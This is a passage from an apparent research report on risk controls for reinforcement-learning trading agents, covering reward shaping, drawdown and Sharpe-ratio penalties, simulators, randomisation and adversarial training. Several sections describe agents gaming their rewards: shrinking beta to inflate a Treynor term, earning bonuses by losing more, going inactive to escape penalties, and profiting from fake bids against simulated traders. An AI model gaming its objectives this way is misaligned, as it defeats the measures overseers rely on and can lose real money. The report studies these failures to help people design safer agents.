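More recent results are also mixed. *Single-Asset Adaptive Leveraged Volatility Control* (2026) applied a 15 per cent volatility target with a leverage limit of 1.5 to an American share fund. Maximum drawdown fell from 55.3 to 38.6 per cent, and to 37.1 per cent when the program also corrected for its past misses. *Stablecoins as Dry Powder* (2026) reports a cryptocurrency backtest in which a benchmark strategy with a 20 per cent target had an actual volatility of 24.3 per cent.

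### Sudden crashes and rebounds

On 10 October 2025, the three currencies in Aldridge and colleagues' data fell by about 14, 22 and 28 per cent within an hour. A program that resizes positions every hour cannot reduce such a loss unless volatility has already risen.

The volatility estimate then falls slowly, which is a disadvantage when the market recovers quickly. MSCI, an index provider, examined strategies that cut exposure when risk passed a limit during the crash and rebound of 2020. Strategies with very strict limits did well because they sold early, as did those with loose limits, which never had to sell. Strategies with intermediate limits did worst because they sold late and missed much of the recovery.

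The American market rebounded even faster after the tariff announcement of April 2025. The S&P 500 had regained its early-April losses by the end of the month, according to BIS's *Understanding the swift market recovery after the April 2025 tariff shock*. The BIS did not study volatility targeting, but a volatility estimate with a 60-day span would still have been high when prices had recovered.

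Scaling can also make a crash worse if many traders use it. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) simulated markets in which every agent had a volatility target and used the same risk model. The agents all detected rising volatility at the same time, so they sold together. Varying how the agents responded reduced the paper's measure of extreme joint selling by 65 per cent, whereas spreading the sales over five days reduced it by only 19 per cent.

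An agent trained on replayed prices never pays for the market impact of the sales its scaling rule forces, because replay leaves that impact out. In a real market, other volatility-targeting funds would be selling at the same time, and the agent would get a worse price.

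## Which other reward terms discourage risk, and how can an agent game them?

Volatility scaling gives an agent no reason to hold less than a full position, so developers who want smaller positions add other terms to the reward. Some of these terms cannot restrain risk, because they do not change the best policy.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that never changes which policy is best. The developer chooses a potential $\Phi$, a function that gives every state a number, and adds

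$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Over an episode, these terms cancel almost completely, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. Counting steps from zero, let $F_k$ be the extra reward at step $k$ and $\Phi_k$ the potential just before it. After $n$ steps, the discounted total is

$$F_0 + \gamma F_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} F_{n-1} = \gamma^n \Phi_n - \Phi_0$$

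If the potential is zero in every final state, only $-\Phi_0$ remains. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

Suppose a developer uses potential-based shaping to discourage drawdown, with $\gamma = 1$ and a potential equal to minus the current drawdown in percentage points. When the account falls 5 per cent below its peak, the agent loses 5 points of reward, which it regains when the account recovers. If the episode ends first, the last step returns the 5 points because the final potential is zero. The shaping rewards therefore sum to zero, however deep the drawdown was. Such a term can speed up learning by giving the agent earlier feedback, but it can't make the agent give up profit for safety.

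Forgetting to set the final potential to zero can change the best policy, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns. In the example, the agent would then be penalised for whatever drawdown remained on the last day. Ng and colleagues also proved that any added term that isn't potential-based can change the best policy in some environments, unless it only rescales the reward. A term that restrains risk therefore has to change the objective, and the new objective may reward behaviour that its designer did not want.

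### Shaping in a game with a known solution

Potential-based shaping doesn't always speed up learning either. Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, trained PPO as a broker in a simulated market. The broker takes orders from an informed trader, who can partly predict prices, and from other clients whose orders arrive at random. It can offset this inventory by trading in the open market. Equations give the best trading rate in every state, so the researchers could measure the agent's mistakes exactly. The reward tracked the value of the broker's cash and inventory, less a penalty on the square of any inventory left at the end.

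The agent came close to the known solution when there were no random client orders, but with them it earned −7.06 on average, while the best policy earned 0.13.

Wong and Campajola then shaped the reward with an ideal potential, the true value of each state under the best policy. This makes the expected reward at each step depend only on how far the action falls short of the best one, so in principle the agent no longer has to look ahead. The average payoff rose by 1.57 across five pairs of training runs, but the 95 per cent interval, from −5.00 to 8.14, is too wide to show any benefit.

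The problem may be the critic, the network that estimates how good each state is. For 120 pairs of nearby actions, its estimates identified the better one 51.7 per cent of the time, about the same as chance. Multiplying the reward by 100, which also leaves the best policy unchanged, lowered the average payoff by 29.24. So a reward change that preserves the best policy can still make it much harder for PPO to find.

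The researchers argue that the network was large enough, because a network of the same shape learned to copy the best actions. However, they ran that test without random client orders, so it is weaker evidence about the case in which PPO failed. A clipping step kept the trading rate within its limit throughout but did not improve the payoff.

### Rewarding the Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio describes a whole period, but an agent usually needs a reward at every step. Moody and Saffell, in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, used the differential Sharpe ratio, which measures how much the latest return changes a running estimate of the ratio. Let $A$ and $B$ be running averages of the returns and the squared returns. After a return $R_t$, each moves a small fraction $\eta$ of the way towards its new value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026) sets $\eta$ to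 about 1/252, because a year has about 252 trading days. The reward is

$$D_t = \frac{B_{t-1}\,(R_t-A_{t-1}) - \tfrac12 A_{t-1}\,(R_t^2-B_{t-1})}{\left(B_{t-1}-A_{t-1}^2\right)^{3/2}}$$

The formula is easier to interpret if $S$ is the current Sharpe ratio and $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the return exceeds its average. It then becomes

$$D = z - \tfrac12\,S\,(z^2-1)$$

The second term penalises unusual returns in either direction when $S$ is positive. Suppose a strategy has averaged 1 per cent a month with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. A return of 5 per cent scores 1.25, but a return of 10 per cent makes the returns so much more variable that it scores −0.31, the same as a return of zero.

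When the strategy has been losing money, $S$ is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus, so the agent can increase its reward by losing more. For example, if the average return is −1 per cent a month, a loss of 5 per cent scores −1.25 and a loss of 10 per cent scores +0.31.

Moody and Saffell trained a system on this reward to take long or short positions in the S&P 500. In a backtest from 1970 to 1994, with trading costs of 0.5 per cent, it had a Sharpe ratio of 0.83, compared with 0.34 for holding the index. A second system, trained with Q-learning, reached 0.63. The two systems also differed in their networks and algorithms, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the reward alone.

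*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) removes the approximation by rewarding each step with the exact change in the Sharpe ratio so far, so the rewards add up to the final ratio. This reward has the form of a potential-based term, but the potential isn't set to zero at the end of the episode, so it changes the objective. The agent also has to observe the running averages, because the same return can raise or lower the ratio depending on earlier returns.

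They trained PPO agents to divide money among 11 sectors of the S&P 500, using five years of data at a time. They selected the best agent on the following year and tested it on the year after that. Over ten such periods, the average Sharpe ratios were:

| Reward | Training | Selection year | Test year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential Sharpe ratio | 10.51 | 1.43 | 0.53 |
| Exact Sharpe ratio | 13.33 | 1.35 | 0.51 |

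The exact reward raised the training score considerably but did not improve the test score. A Sharpe ratio above 10 from trading sector indices is implausibly high. The agents had evidently overfitted to the years they trained on, and measuring risk more accurately in the reward only helped them fit those years better.

### Charging for positions and inventory

A simpler approach is to subtract a multiple of the squared position. Chaouki, Hardiman and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Deterministic Portfolio Optimization*, used the reward

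$$r = \text{position}\times\text{return} - \text{trading cost} - \lambda\,\text{position}^2$$

When volatility is constant, this is equivalent to penalising the variance of profits. If volatility doubles, the variance of a given position's profits quadruples, so $\lambda$ would have to quadruple too for the penalties to stay equivalent.

Without trading costs, the best position is $p/(2\lambda)$, where $p$ is the predicted return. With $\lambda = 0.3$, a prediction of 1 leads to a position of 1.67 and a prediction of 3 to a position of 5. The penalty shrinks every position in the same proportion but sets no maximum.

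Chaouki and colleagues also trained agents under a hard position cap of 2, enforced by clipping. Half of the 16 agents failed to converge until they added a smooth penalty on proposals well beyond the cap. The penalty is about 0.001 at the cap itself, 10 at a position of 2.5 and nearly 20 beyond 3. It hardly affects the best policy, which never has to propose more than 2. When the network proposes positions well beyond the cap, the penalty pushes it back during training, which clipping alone does not do.

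A market maker needs a different kind of charge, because it acquires inventory as a by-product of quoting prices. Spooner and Savani (2018), in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents rewarded with plain profit tended to build up inventory and speculate on it. They reduced the reward for such gains:

$$r = \text{profit} - \max\left(0,\ \eta \times \text{inventory} \times \text{price change}\right)$$

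With $\eta = 0.6$, a gain of 10 on the inventory counts as 4, while a loss of 10 counts in full. If the two are equally likely, holding the inventory lowers the agent's reward by 3 on average. This asymmetric damping therefore acts as a penalty that grows with both the inventory and the volatility of the price. Spooner and Savani also tried a symmetric version that shrinks gains and losses alike. If gains and losses average zero before this damping, they also average zero after it, so it gives the agent no reason to hold less.

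The agents were tested on recorded order books for ten European shares. Compared with a reward of plain profit, asymmetric damping reduced the standard deviation of daily profit for all ten. Average profit rose for five shares and fell for the other five. For HSBC, asymmetric damping raised average daily profit from −12.45 to 13.88 and cut the standard deviation from 155.31 to 10.60, in units of ten thousand bid-ask spreads. With symmetric damping, HSBC's average was −11.80 and the standard deviation rose to 214.15.

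All these agents had the same inventory limit of 10,000 shares, long or short, so the large difference in risk came entirely from the reward. The agents' trades could not affect the order books, although Spooner and Savani argue that the orders were too small for this to matter.

### Drawdown penalties

A drawdown penalty can apply to the level of the drawdown or only to increases in it. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026) penalizes the squared level every day. *PPO-HRAP* (2026) penalizes only increases, and does so more heavily when the VIX, an index of the US stock volatility implied by option prices, is unusually high.

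Penalising the level of drawdown and penalising only increases in it create different incentives after a loss. Suppose an account falls 5 per cent and the agent moves everything into cash. A penalty on the level continues until the agent recovers the loss, which gives it a reason to start trading again. A penalty on increases applies only once, and further trading risks another, so the agent has a reason to stay in cash.

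Abbade and Costa combine the differential Sharpe ratio with a penalty on the square of each day's increase in drawdown. Because the increase is squared, an agent can reduce the penalty by spreading the same loss over several days. A fall of 10 percentage points in one day incurs a penalty of 100 units, but ten daily falls of 1 point incur only 10 in total. The Sharpe term would still count against the losses.

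The weight of a penalty matters as much as its form. The formula in *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces* is

$$r_t = 0.0001\,\frac{\Delta W_t}{W_0} - 0.1\left(\frac{W_{\text{peak}}-W_t}{W_{\text{peak}}}\right)^2$$

where $W$ is the value of the account and $W_0$ its starting value. A gain of 1 per cent of the starting value earns 0.000001, while a 5 per cent drawdown costs 0.00025 a day, or 250 times as much. An agent trained on exactly this formula would have very little reason to own shares. If the program measured gains in dollars instead, a 1 per cent gain on a million-dollar account would earn 1, and the agent could almost ignore the penalty.

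### Tail losses and average limits

An agent can also train directly on CVaR. If $L$ is the loss over an episode and $\beta$ the confidence level, a standard formula is

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta = \min_q\left[\,q + \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\,L-q)\right]}{1-\beta}\right]$$

The best $q$ is the value at risk. In the ten-month example near the start of this report, $q$ is 2 at the 80 per cent level. Only the month that lost 4 exceeds $q$, by 2, so the average excess over the ten months is 0.2. Dividing this by the tail probability, $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$, gives 1, and adding $q$ gives 3, the same CVaR as before.

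During training, the algorithm adjusts $q$ and the policy together. Only losses above $q$ carry information about the tail, and at the 95 per cent level these occur in about 50 of every 1,000 episodes. Learning is therefore slow, and the result depends on the simulator's few worst episodes. As the hedging experiments showed, the confidence level also determines how profitable a bet must look before the agent makes it.

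All these penalties require the developer to choose a weight. The standard soft constraint described earlier, known as a Lagrangian method, adjusts the weight automatically:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \kappa\,(\hat J_c - d)\right)$$

Here $\hat J_c$ is the average cost in recent episodes, $d$ is the target and $\kappa$ is a small step size. If the target is a maximum drawdown of 5 per cent and recent episodes averaged 8 per cent, the weight rises and the next policy takes less risk.

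Because the target applies only to the average, a policy with a 3 per cent drawdown in 95 of 100 episodes and a 43 per cent drawdown in the other 5 meets it exactly. The developer can instead limit breaches to, say, 1 per cent of episodes, but those breaches can be any size. In the allocation experiments already described, breaches were also frequent when the agent was trained with penalties.

The method also adjusts $\lambda$ to the simulator. If the simulated market is so calm that the agent never approaches the target, $\lambda$ falls to zero and the agent learns the same policy it would learn without a target.

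### Adding many terms at once

Developers sometimes combine several measures in the hope that an agent can't exploit them all. Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, used four:

$$\mathcal{R} = w_1 R_{\text{ann}} - w_2\,\sigma_{\text{down}} + w_3\,\frac{\mu_p-\mu_b}{\beta_p} + w_4\,\frac{R_{\text{ann}}-R_f}{\beta_p}$$

The first term is the annual return, and the second penalises the typical size of losses. The third rewards an average return, $\mu_p$, above a benchmark's, $\mu_b$. The fourth is the Treynor ratio, the return above the risk-free rate $R_f$ per unit of market risk. Market risk is the portfolio's beta, $\beta_p$, which measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market.

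Because the Treynor ratio divides excess return by beta, an agent can raise its reward without earning any more by making its portfolio nearly unrelated to the market. With an excess return of 5 per cent, the ratio is 0.05 if beta is 1 but 1.0 if beta is 0.05, a twentyfold increase. If beta is negative, a loss produces a positive reward: an excess return of −5 per cent divided by a beta of −0.1 is +0.5. Srivastava and colleagues assume that beta stays between about 0.3 and 3, which keeps the reward bounded, but their agent can take short and neutral positions, so beta isn't guaranteed to stay in that range.

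The paper reports that a PPO agent trading Nvidia shares reached a peak profit of 42 per cent with a maximum drawdown of 8 per cent. Rival strategies on a commercial platform reached a peak profit of 38 per cent and had drawdowns of up to 15 per cent. On Broadcom, the agent earned 36.4 per cent a year, but the paper compares this with the historical average of the S&P 500 rather than the return from holding Broadcom. The experiments did not include agents trained with one reward term removed, so they do not show whether combining the terms helped.

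Saidd trained seven agents on hourly euro-dollar prices, starting with a reward based on profit alone and adding terms in stages. The full reward has 11 terms, including profit after costs and penalties for volatility, drawdown, frequent trading, use of margin and forced liquidation. The simulator charged spreads, commissions, slippage and overnight financing in every run.

The Sharpe ratios, in order, were 0.41, 0.24, 0.64, 0.69, 0.59, 0.41 and 0.77. The final agent also had the highest return, 57 per cent, and the smallest maximum drawdown, 2.3 per cent. The profit-only agent returned 28 per cent with a drawdown of 10.5 per cent. These results come from one random seed and the training data, so they show how well each agent fitted those prices. The paper lists the reward terms for the first and last agents only, so readers cannot tell what caused the drops in between.

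At least one penalty, the one on martingale trading (adding to a losing position), did not have its intended effect. On Saidd's measure, the average depth of such additions was 0.121 for the profit-only agent and 0.169 for the agent trained on the full reward, which includes every penalty. Changing the available actions made more difference than any change to the reward. With three actions instead of ten, the agent trained on the full reward had a Sharpe ratio of 2.43 and a maximum drawdown of 0.3 per cent, but returned only 33 per cent.

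The program also clips each reward to the range from −1 to 1, although the forced-liquidation penalty has a weight of 2. Clipping makes learning more stable, but once the reward has reached −1, the agent receives no further penalty for making a bad outcome worse.

### Losses that the simulator leaves out

Each of these terms can measure only the losses that occur in training. Suppose a strategy earns 1 per cent in most months but has a 2 per cent chance each month of losing 60 per cent. Selling insurance against crashes has roughly this pattern. The expected monthly return is negative:

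$$0.98\times 1\% - 0.02\times 60\% = -0.22\%$$

The probability that five years of data contain no such loss is $0.98^{60}$, or about 30 per cent. In a simulator fitted to data without the loss, the strategy earns 1 per cent every month, which compounds to 82 per cent over the five years. It has no drawdown or volatility, and even its CVaR is a gain. A Lagrangian method would reduce its penalty to zero. An agent that maximises any of these rewards will take as large a position in the strategy as its limits allow.

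The problem gets worse when an agent has more strategies to choose from. With 20 strategies of this kind whose losses are independent, the chance that at least one has a clean five-year record is 99.9 per cent, and training will tend to find it. Real crashes often hit many strategies at once, which lowers that chance but makes the eventual loss larger.

An agent can game some risk measures even when the simulator is correct. The 95 per cent value at risk, for example, is unaffected by the size of a loss that has a 2 per cent probability. If a strategy earned 1.5 per cent in ordinary months but had a 2 per cent chance each month of a crash that lost 60 per cent, its expected return would be positive, and an agent with only a value-at-risk limit would take the largest position it could. The strategy's CVaR, the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of months, would be about 23 per cent, so a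 CVaR limit would restrain the agent if the simulator included the crash.

### Agents that stop trading

An agent can also avoid a risk penalty by doing nothing. Whether this is its best policy depends on the shape of the penalty near zero. A squared penalty is almost flat there, so a small position adds very little penalty. In Chaouki and colleagues' model with proportional trading costs, doubling the penalty weight $\lambda$ halves every position but never makes the agent stop trading.

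A penalty proportional to the position can make an agent stop taking positions. Suppose an agent faces Spooner and Savani's asymmetric damping with $\eta = 0.6$ and can hold an asset that gains 0.05 per cent a day on average, with a daily volatility of 1 per cent. The average reward for holding it is about −0.2 per cent a day, so the agent does best to hold nothing. The average gain would have to exceed about 0.36 per cent a day for the position to be worthwhile. This threshold is reasonable for a market maker that should not speculate, but it would make a trend-following agent miss nearly every opportunity.

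Spooner and Savani's final agent, which combined this damping with a richer description of the market, was nearly inactive in one Milan-listed stock. It held 1 share on average, and its daily profit was barely distinguishable from zero. Aldridge and colleagues' cryptocurrency agents, which had also faced a strong risk penalty, learned to hold nothing in two of three currencies. Such agents score perfectly on drawdown and limit breaches, so a developer also has to check how much they trade.

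Inactivity does not always come from a penalty. Nand and Guney (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making*, trained one market maker on profit alone and another with added penalties for excess inventory and low cash. The agent without penalties went through long periods of earning exactly nothing. Nand and Guney suggest that it found most trades unprofitable and set its buy and sell prices so far apart that nobody would trade with it. The agent with penalties set its prices closer together and earned more.

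## Does a better simulator work where limits on the agent do not?

An alternative to action limits and risk penalties is to fix the simulator so that the agent has no false profits to find. Reweighting simulated paths to remove their drift corrects a single error. Three broader methods are adding simulated traders who respond to the agent, training the agent across many different simulators, and letting an adversary choose the market conditions.

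### Markets that respond to the agent

In a reactive simulated market, such as an agent-based one, other traders respond to the agent's orders, so the agent trades at prices it has helped to move. Overtrading therefore lowers its reward during training.

Instead of writing rules for these traders, Zhang and Yu learned their behaviour from data, in four steps:

1. They took minute-by-minute prices of QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100, from 2019 to 2024 and cut them at major peaks and troughs, which they picked by hand.
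2. Within a period, they labelled each minute "buy", "sell" or "hold" according to what the price did later, and trained a network to imitate the labels. Ten such networks became the simulated traders.
3. They trained a further network to weigh the ten traders' actions and predict the next price change, using recorded prices as the target.
4. They put a reinforcement-learning agent into this market, with a 0.5 per cent trading fee and a reward equal to the change in its account over the past 230 minutes.

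They then tested the agent on 12 periods of recorded prices that it had not seen:

| | New agent | Buy and hold | Agent trained on recorded prices | Imitation agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 1.98% | 0.96% | 0.97% | −0.64% |
| Average maximum drawdown | 4.97% | 9.11% | 9.11% | 2.98% |
| Return in rising markets | 12.24% | 18.64% | 18.64% | 0.91% |
| Return in falling markets | −6.63% | −14.19% | −14.19% | −1.25% |
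| Return in sideways markets | 0.32% | −1.56% | −1.55% | −1.57% |

Much of this seems to come from holding less of the fund. An account with 55 per cent in the fund and the rest in cash would have had about the same drawdown as the new agent, and would have returned roughly 10.3, −7.8 and −0.9 per cent in the three kinds of market. The agent did one to two percentage points better in each, which could be skill, but 12 periods are too few to tell. A simple position cap would have cut the drawdown about as much. Zhang and Yu also say their agent had the best risk-adjusted return, but the imitation agent had a higher Sharpe ratio in their results.

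The agent also probably learned little about market impact from the simulator. The price network learned from prices recorded in a market where the agent never traded, so the data did not show how far an extra order would move the price. The network has one input for each imitation trader, and the paper does not explain how the agent's own action enters the network.

Simulated traders can also be a new source of false profit. Byrd's agent, for example, earned most of its money from traders who kept falling for its fake bids. Zhang and Yu's imitation traders respond to moving averages, so an agent might learn to buy until the averages rise, wait for the others to follow and then sell to them. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) acknowledges that it is hard to show rigorously that a simulated market is an adequate substitute for a real one. One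 partial remedy is to attack the simulator to find its weaknesses before an agent exploits them. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* did this to a neural order-book generator and used the results to make the generator more realistic and robust.

### Separating impact from luck

A reactive simulator makes it possible to run the same day with and without the agent's order. Olby, Bacalum and colleagues (2025), in *Right Place, Right Time*, used this to split slippage into two parts:

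$$\text{slippage} = \text{market impact} + \text{market risk}$$

Suppose a seller starts when the price is 100 and receives 98 on average, a total slippage of 2. If the price at the same moments would have averaged 101 without the order, the order's impact was 3 and the market moved 1 in the seller's favour.

The simulator, fitted to Hang Seng index futures, contains trend-followers, market makers and several other kinds of trader. The agent had to sell 5,000 units in 1,000 equal orders. It chose only when to sell, by setting the centre and width of one or two peaks in its selling during the day, and it could not react to prices.

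Olby and colleagues compared the results with the efficient frontier of Almgren and Chriss, a standard benchmark for executing large orders. The frontier consists of the schedules $x$ that minimise

$$E(x) + \lambda V(x)$$

where $E$ is the average cost, $V$ its variance and $\lambda$ the trader's aversion to risk. They estimated it by simulating 190 schedules that sell at an even pace between different start and end times.

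| Schedule | Market risk | Impact | Slippage | Distance from frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even pace all day | −8.47 | 42.57 | 34.09 | 13.60 |
| In proportion to volume | −5.33 | 40.90 | 35.58 | 19.54 |
| Agent trained on slippage, one peak | −11.24 | 42.50 | 31.26 | 0.13 |
| Agent trained on slippage, two peaks | −28.75 | 48.54 | 19.79 | 3.07 |
| Agent trained on impact, one peak | −6.84 | 31.44 | 24.60 | 0.62 |

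The two-peak agent had the lowest slippage, but its impact was higher than that of either simple schedule. Its whole advantage came from selling when the price happened to be high, which would have looked like skilful execution if slippage had not been split into impact and market risk. Olby and colleagues suspect that the agent took the shortcut of reducing market risk because that was easier than reducing impact. Ten simulated runs of one test day cannot show whether such timing would work again.

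The result for the agent trained on impact alone is more convincing. This agent reduced impact by about a quarter by selling mostly in the busy period after lunch. But the researchers trained it on a simulation of 11 September 2023 and tested it on one of 12 September, and the two simulations had almost the same impact rule: the price moved with net demand raised to the power 0.707 on the first day and 0.705 on the second. The frontier also came from this simulator, so a schedule close to it is nearly optimal in the simulator but may not be in the real Hong Kong market.

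### Training across many simulators

Domain randomisation changes the simulator's parameters from one training episode to the next, so a trick that relies on one particular value stops working. The method comes from robotics. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which a vision system trained only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions could locate real objects to about 1.5 centimetres.

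If $\theta$ stands for the simulator's parameters and $\rho$ for the distribution they come from, the agent now maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\left[J(\pi,\theta)\right]$$

Chionas, Kleitsikas and colleagues (2026), in *SAiFE-gym*, applied this to an agent that supplies money to a cryptocurrency pool, where other traders pay a fee to swap one asset for another. Each episode drew a volatility between 0.01 and 0.05 and a base order rate between 300 and 600. The agent observed neither number, so it had to find a policy that worked reasonably well across both ranges. The researchers tested it at 20 combinations, 11 of them outside the training range. Everything else stayed fixed, including a price with no drift and a single size for every incoming trade, so the agent could still exploit an error in either.

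In the earlier example of missing market impact, the agent's real profit depends heavily on the range of impact coefficients used in training. An agent that used a fraction $q$ of its position limit earned $4q - 12q^2$ in the real market, but its simulator left out the second term. If the developer adds that term with a coefficient drawn uniformly between 0 and 12, the average simulated profit becomes $4q - 6q^2$, so the agent chooses $q = 1/3$ and breaks even in the real market. With a range from 0 to 3, the agent would still take the full position and lose 8.

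Developers can automatically widen the ranges over which simulator parameters vary as the policy improves, as OpenAI did when it trained a robot hand to handle a Rubik's Cube. This helps determine how far to vary each parameter, but developers still have to choose which ones to vary.

Randomisation can also fail because errors cancel in the average. Spooner and Savani (2020), in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a market maker in a simple model with three parameters: the price's drift, the arrival rate of orders, and how quickly the chance of a fill falls as a quote moves away from the market price. The randomised version drew each episode's drift uniformly from −5 to 5. The agent's inventory did not depend on the drift, so holding inventory cost nothing on average, and an agent rewarded only for profit had no reason to hold less.

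The results fit this argument. When Spooner and Savani moved agents from the standard market to randomised ones, the variance of final wealth rose by 98.1 per cent for agents trained in the standard market and by 86.0 per cent for those trained with randomisation. Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2023), in *Robust Market Making*, repeated the experiment with SAC and found a much larger benefit. In the standard market, training with randomisation raised the ratio of average final wealth to its standard deviation from 5.93 to 14.79, while average wealth fell from 66.77 to 61.00. Since random drift should not change the best inventory policy, much of that gain may come from chance differences in how the networks trained.

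A developer can also train several specialists instead of a single policy for all markets. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (Fernández Vicente, 2025) uses the agent-based simulator ABIDES to train market makers against zero, one, five and seven learning competitors. It then combines policies with a method that gives recent results more weight, so the mixture can shift when the market changes.

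### An adversary that sets the market

Adversarial training replaces the random draw with an opponent. The agent maximises its result in the worst market that the opponent can choose from a permitted set $\Theta$:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ J(\pi,\theta)$$

In the impact example, an adversary restricted to coefficients from 0 to 12 always picks 12, and the agent settles on the true best position of 1/6. The table compares the profits of the three agents in markets with different impact:

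| Training | Position | Impact 0 | Impact 12 | Impact 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No impact | 1 | 4.00 | −8.00 | −20.00 |
| Random, 0 to 12 | 1/3 | 1.33 | 0.00 | −1.33 |
| Adversary, 0 to 12 | 1/6 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

With this protection, the agent earns only a small profit when market conditions are favorable. An adversary that could raise the coefficient to 120 would leave the agent with a position of 1/60, and one that could also eliminate the trade's edge would stop the agent from trading.

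Spooner and Savani's adversary chose the same three parameters within the same ranges, but it chose them at every step and observed the agent's inventory. It learned to make the price fall whenever the agent owned the asset and rise whenever the agent was short. An agent that held 10 units throughout a session would lose 50 on average from these price moves, compared with a typical profit of about 67, so the agent learned to keep its inventory close to zero.

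These are the results in the standard market, where the last column gives the standard deviation of final inventory. The penalty is a charge of 0.01 times the squared inventory at each step:

| Training | Penalty | Average final wealth | Wealth divided by its standard deviation | Spread of inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard market | no | 67.0 | 5.57 | 7.55 |
| Random markets | no | 66.7 | 5.65 | 7.14 |
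| Adversary | no | 65.1 | 9.78 | 1.94 |
| Standard market | yes | 63.4 | 9.36 | 1.45 |
| Random markets | yes | 64.0 | 9.54 | 1.31 |
| Adversary | yes | 62.9 | 9.43 | 1.19 |

Training against the adversary nearly doubled the risk-adjusted result with little loss of profit. The inventory penalty did almost as well in the unmodified simulator, and combining the two brought no further gain, so a better simulator and a shaped reward are close substitutes for this risk. With the adversary, designers didn't have to guess that inventory was the problem, but they did have to give it control of the drift. Adversaries that controlled only the arrival rate or only the chance of a fill produced agents no better than ordinary training did.

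Spooner and Savani warn that combining an adversary with an inventory penalty may produce agents that try to avoid trading. Wang and colleagues let their agents choose not to quote, but the agents still quoted on both sides more than 95 per cent of the time. The bounds on the adversary probably explain this. Even with the fewest orders and the lowest chance of a fill that the adversary could choose, a market maker with no inventory could earn about 41 per session, compared with 69 in the standard market. Because trading was always worthwhile, the experiment provides little evidence about an adversary with wider powers.

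An adversary can also be another trader. Gao, Lui and Hernandez-Leal (2021), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Agents for Trading Markets*, trained an agent to earn high and steady profits in a replayed market for one stock, against an opponent that acted to make those profits low and erratic. When tested with the opponent present, this agent had a Sharpe ratio of 0.93, compared with 0.53 for an agent trained without the opponent. That test favoured the first agent because it had already trained against the opponent. When traders placing random orders disturbed the market instead, the ratios were closer, at 1.07 and 0.95.

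Later tests in more complex markets have made the advantage of adversarial training less certain. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, tested market makers in 19 markets, some with price impact and orders that arrive in bursts. An agent trained against Spooner and Savani's kind of adversary had a better average across its worst tenth of outcomes than one trained with randomisation in 9 markets, and a worse average in 10. Their explanation is that the adversary keeps returning to a few bad markets, so the agent sees too little of the others.

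Their own method gives the adversary control of the new features and the agent a network with memory. It beat randomisation in 18 of the 19 markets, but the randomised agent had no memory, so the gain may come from the memory rather than the adversary. All the agents also seem undertrained, with about 4,000 training sessions instead of a million. In the standard market, which has the same parameters as Spooner and Savani's, the best of them earned 27, compared with more than 65 for the earlier agents.

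*Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance* (2025) does not simulate market impact. Its agent trains on recorded prices but prepares for the worst in a set of possible price changes. Most earlier methods use symmetric sets, which treat a rise and a fall alike, while the paper's sets have a direction, as market impact does.

### What each approach adds

A cap and a repaired simulator protect against different mistakes. In the impact example, suppose a firm caps the position at a quarter of the old limit. On a day when the trade's edge is 2 basis points instead of 5, an agent trained without impact still takes the full quarter and loses 0.5. The agent trained with random impact takes only 1/12 and breaks even, because it has learned that a weak signal does not justify a large trade, which it could not learn from a fixed cap.

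The cap is useful when the developer has chosen the wrong range. If the true impact coefficient is 24 and the edge is 5, the randomised agent would take a position of 1/3 and lose 1.33 without the cap. The cap limits the position to 1/4 and reduces the loss to 0.5. An action limit works even if nobody predicted which part of the simulator was wrong.

A better simulator helps most with limits on outcomes, such as drawdown or CVaR, because the agent learns to respect these limits only from simulated losses. A developer can also test a finished policy by training an adversary that is rewarded for causing a drawdown beyond the limit. If the adversary succeeds under plausible market conditions, the policy needs a smaller position cap or more training.

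Zhang and Yu still want both a better simulator and limits on the agent. Before their agent trades real money, they plan to add an order book to the simulator and run the agent for several months on a broker's paper-trading system. They also call for hard position limits, live monitoring and a switch that stops the agent.

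## What happens when constrained agents leave their simulator?

Researchers can test a trained agent in five settings, listed here from the least realistic to the most:

| Test | Errors it can reveal | Errors it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New episodes in the training simulator | Poor learning, memorised price paths, broken action limits | Any error in the simulator |
| A different simulator | Reliance on an assumption that only the first simulator makes | Errors common to both simulators |
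| Later historical prices | False drift, volatility or correlations | Market impact, late or missed fills |
| Paper trading | Use of future data, slow decisions, rejected orders | Market impact, some missed fills |
| Real money | All of these, at the size traded | The impact of larger orders, and crashes that did not happen |

In paper trading, a broker or exchange fills imaginary orders at live prices. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) describes a language-model system that ran a $100,000 paper account for 102 trading days. The prices, timing and order rejections were real, but the orders could not move the market.

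Backtests also leave out market impact, no matter how recent the prices are. A simulator that models market impact can therefore expose overtrading that a backtest misses, even if the simulator is less realistic in other ways.

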